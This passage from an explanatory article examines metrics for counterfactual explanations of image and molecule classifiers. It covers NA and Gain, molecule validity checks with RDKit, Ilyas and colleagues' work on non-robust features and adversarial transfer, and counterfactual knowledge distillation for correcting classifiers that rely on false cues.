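Of CF²'s flips, 97.2% transferred, but none gave a valid molecule. The lack of valid molecules may be partly an artefact of the conversion. CF² only deletes bonds, and Bechtoldt and Bender kept the original type of every remaining bond. The bonds in a benzene ring are labelled aromatic, and RDKit rejects an incomplete aromatic system. If CF² deletes one bond from the ring, the other five are still labelled aromatic and the molecule fails. Deleting bonds cannot give an atom too many bonds, so the retained labels probably explain much of the failure. Relabelling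 the remaining bonds as single and double might have produced valid molecules. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of compounds that may cause mutations, 51.0% of CF²'s attempts flipped both classifiers, and nearly all of these gave valid molecules (50.8% of attempts).

UCExplainer provides somewhat better evidence, although a conversion affects its results too. It edits bond types but can mark one bond as several types at once, so Bechtoldt and Bender kept only the highest-scoring type for each bond before evaluating the molecules. This step may have made some molecules invalid. But the bond-aware classifier and RDKit were both applied to the same converted molecules, and on Benzene 91.0% of the flips transferred while none was valid. C2Explainer, which can add bonds as well as delete them, had a similar result on Mutagenicity, even though Bechtoldt and Bender treated every added bond as a single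 bond, the choice least likely to break a rule. It flipped both classifiers for 55.8% of the molecules, but only 0.2% of all attempts also passed RDKit.

NA and validity sometimes move together. When Bechtoldt and Bender steered GDCE-I more strongly towards the target class on Mutagenicity, its flip rate rose from 74.0% to 99.8%, but NA, the share of flips that transferred, fell from 94% to about 90%, and the share that were valid molecules fell from 85% to 78%. A low NA can therefore be a warning sign for plausibility too, but the results for UCExplainer and C2Explainer show that a high NA does not guarantee it.

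A valid molecule that flips both classifiers may still not have changed its true class. On Benzene, one can check this by looking for the ring. Of GDCE-I's valid counterfactuals for the bond-aware classifier, 86.4% had lost or gained the ring as intended. The classifier misclassified the other 13.6%, about 20 molecules out of 500 attempts, although it had made no errors on the test set. Only about five of all the flips in this experiment failed to transfer to the surrogate, so it must have misclassified most of these 20 molecules too. Judged by RDKit's checks, they are on-manifold adversarial examples that NA accepts.

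### Why an unrealistic pattern can fool both classifiers

NA filters out flips that depend on one classifier's particular weights, but not flips that exploit a weakness the surrogate shares with that classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues give the extreme case of a single pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. A method that added this pattern to every photograph could get perfect NA and NAFR scores without making any plausible changes.

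Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain how classifiers come to share such weaknesses. They define a feature as any function u that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the two classes written as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · u(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. In other words, u tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

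E[min over δ of y · u(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose that y · u(x) averages 0.5, and that an invisible change to the pixels can shift it by 2. The feature u helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an attack lowers the average to −1.5, and the feature then indicates the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using it because the training data contain no attacks.

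They tested whether such features really help to classify ordinary images:

1. Take an image from CIFAR-10, for example a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier calls the image a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone and test it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

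Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. Yet with randomly chosen target classes, the new classifier got 63.3% of the normal test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a stricter version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so anything a person can see in the images pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The slight pixel changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them.

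This also explains why attacks transfer. Classifiers trained on data from the same source tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that exploits these patterns in one classifier will probably work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original classifier most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. A surrogate is even more likely than an independent classifier to learn the patterns, because it is trained to reproduce the outputs of a classifier that uses them.

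Not all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. NA would reject these perturbations but accept many of those in the relabelling experiment.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that meaningless-looking patterns can transfer, but they studied changes too small to see. SCE's masks are plainly visible, so this result does not show that the masks contain such patterns. The line between meaningful and meaningless patterns may also be less sharp than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are often entangled with robust ones, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be related to something a person would recognise.

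Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations, including counterfactuals, to be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. Methods that force explanations to look sensible hide some of what the classifier uses, which supports the earlier objection to generative models. A high NA therefore doesn't show whether the classifier responds to darker hair or to a pattern that no person could name.

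NA and NAFR also have a simpler limitation: neither compares the counterfactual with the factual. Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that a method could therefore get a perfect NAFR by returning a typical member of the target class for every query.

### Retraining a classifier on its own counterfactuals

Gain is meant to avoid these problems by testing whether counterfactuals are useful. It relies on counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which removes a classifier's dependence on a false cue. Researchers call classifiers that depend on such cues "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

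The 2026 version works as follows, with the blond classifier as the example:

1. Take a photograph from the training data, say of a blond woman, and search for a counterfactual that the classifier calls "not blond".
2. Discard the counterfactual if the classifier was already wrong about the original photograph, if its decision did not flip, or if an outlier score marks the new image as too unlike the data.
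3. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. The teacher can be a person or another classifier.
4. If the hair is now dark, the flip was justified, and the counterfactual is discarded. If the woman has only acquired a beard, add the image to the training data with its original label, "blond".
5. When enough images have been collected, continue training the classifier on the old and new data together.

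The classifier therefore sees many bearded blond people and learns that a beard is not evidence against blond hair. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the procedure, also kept the justified counterfactuals and gave them the target label.

Gain compares the classifier's accuracy before and after:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

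If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the classifier's error falls from 30% to 21%. That is a 30% reduction, so Gain is 30%. The 2025 benchmark measures accuracy on test data without the planted correlation. The 2026 benchmark averages the accuracies for four groups, which on this task are blond women, blond men, non-blond women, and non-blond men. A classifier that relies on sex does badly on blond men, who count as much in the average as any other group.

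Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested how much the results depend on the teacher. On Square, they used a classifier trained on unbiased data (an "oracle"), a person, and a program that knew where in the image the relevant feature was. All three improved the classifier they taught, the oracle most. A fourth teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the improvement must come from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images alone.

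Bender, Delzer and colleagues also applied the procedure to a naturally occurring false cue. The task was to distinguish two stages of ovarian follicles in microscope images from rats. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but later follicles are usually bigger, so a classifier can get most of them right by size alone. With SCE as the counterfactual method, CFKD raised the average group accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%, a Gain of about 53%.

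### Whether Gain should come first

Bender, Kunz and colleagues put Gain ahead of all their other scores, mainly because it is finally measured on real photographs that no counterfactual method has altered. A pattern that fools the classifier, the surrogate and the oracle raises the other scores but should not raise Gain. If the oracle classifies the hair as changed, step 4 discards the image. Otherwise, the classifier learns to ignore a pattern that does not occur in the test photographs anyway.

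DAE illustrates the kind of failure Gain can detect. On CelebA-Blond, it had an NA of 95.4% but an average Gain of only 5.0% (standard deviation 13.8 over four seeds). Its single direction changes hair colour and sex together. Many of its counterfactuals probably count as justified because the hair is darker, so the classifier's additional reliance on sex goes uncorrected.

But Gain measures only one part of what a faithful explanation does. The 2026 version discards counterfactuals that correctly show the classifier's use of hair colour and counts only those that expose an error. A method that explained only the classifier's valid reasons would therefore have a Gain of zero. Gain also requires a classifier with a known false cue and test data in which that cue doesn't help, so the 2025 benchmark reports no Gain for the two ordinary CelebA classifiers.

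A method can also achieve a high Gain with few good counterfactuals. On Square in the 2026 benchmark, DiME averaged a Gain of 69.1% over four seeds, although its NAFR was 8.0% and its NA 32.7%. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable examples may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. But a method that works for 8% of images is of little use to someone who wants to know why one particular image got its label.

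The size of Gain also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the fidelity of the counterfactuals. Bender, Kunz and colleagues varied one part of DiDAE's pipeline at a time on CelebA-Blond, using a single seed:

| Version | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Standard: ResNet-18, oracle judges each image | 32.7 |
| A person judges whole groups of images at once | 20.9 |
| Linear classifier on foundation-model features instead of ResNet-18 | 70.6 |
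| Different image decoder | 18.3 |

Changing the teacher lowered the score by 11.8 points, about as much as the whole difference between DiDAE and SCE on this task (12.1 points). The new decoder almost halved Gain, although DiDAE's NA hardly changed (from 84.6% to 84.8%) and its unbiasedness, the score for whether edits change the right feature, rose slightly. If Gain mainly measured fidelity, it should not have fallen this much when NA and unbiasedness did not fall.

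On CelebA-Blond, DiDAE also had the advantage of a dictionary of directions built from the labels "Blond Hair", which defines the class, and "Male", which is the false cue. SCE had to find both by itself. Labels are not always necessary, since a dictionary built without them gave almost the same Gain on Square (78.2%, compared with 79.2% with labels), but Bender, Kunz and colleagues made no such comparison for faces. On Camelyon17, where the dictionary used no labels, DiDAE had a Gain of 35.0 ± 10.0% over four seeds, and SCE had 22.2% in its only run. On Square, with four seeds each, SCE was clearly ahead, with 90.6% to DiDAE's 77.0%.

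Rankings by Gain can also change with the protocol. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues ran CFKD with different counterfactual methods on smiling faces with the copyright tag, group accuracy afterwards was nearly the same with ACE (79.4%) and SCE (79.6%). On the same kind of task in the 2025 benchmark, SCE's Gain was almost twice ACE's.

Dividing by the remaining error also makes Gain unstable for classifiers that are already accurate. In one test, Bender, Kunz and colleagues corrected a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars partly by the railway tracks. The average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%. But one of the four groups, freight cars with tracks, contained only 28 test images. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole improvement.

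Gain is therefore good evidence that a set of counterfactuals, together with a particular teacher, can repair a particular flaw. The last column of the Benzene table comes closer to measuring fidelity, because it counts the counterfactuals that are valid and also flip both classifiers. This count is possible only because RDKit can check each molecule, whereas a person would have to check faces.

### Judgements by people

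Bender and colleagues described Gain in 2025 as a simulated human study in which the oracle takes the place of the user. The advantages they see are that anyone can repeat the study exactly and that it doesn't reward explanations merely for showing what people expected. Such bias is a serious concern, because someone who assumes that a classifier relies on hair colour may well prefer a counterfactual with darker hair, even if the classifier relies on sex.

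However, an oracle is itself a neural network. It can detect changes too faint for a person to notice, and a cluttered picture does not confuse it the way it can confuse a person. The results from the human teacher on Square are more direct evidence that people can use these counterfactuals, but the images there show only a square on a plain background. In the railway car experiments, the human teacher was the study's first author.

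Bender, Kunz and colleagues cite user studies of another kind of explanation, heat maps that mark the important regions of an image. The maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than showing them the most similar training images did, and automatic scores for the maps hardly predicted how useful they were. NA and Gain could likewise be poor predictors of how useful counterfactuals are.

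Bender, Kunz and colleagues themselves call Gain "coarse and teacher-dependent" and propose a study in which people would judge unselected counterfactuals from every method without knowing which method made them. Such a study should at least ask whether each altered image could be a real photograph, which would measure how realistic SCE's masks look. It should also ask participants who have seen several counterfactuals to predict the classifier's decisions about new images, such as one of a blond man. Someone who has learned how the classifier works should be able to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers.
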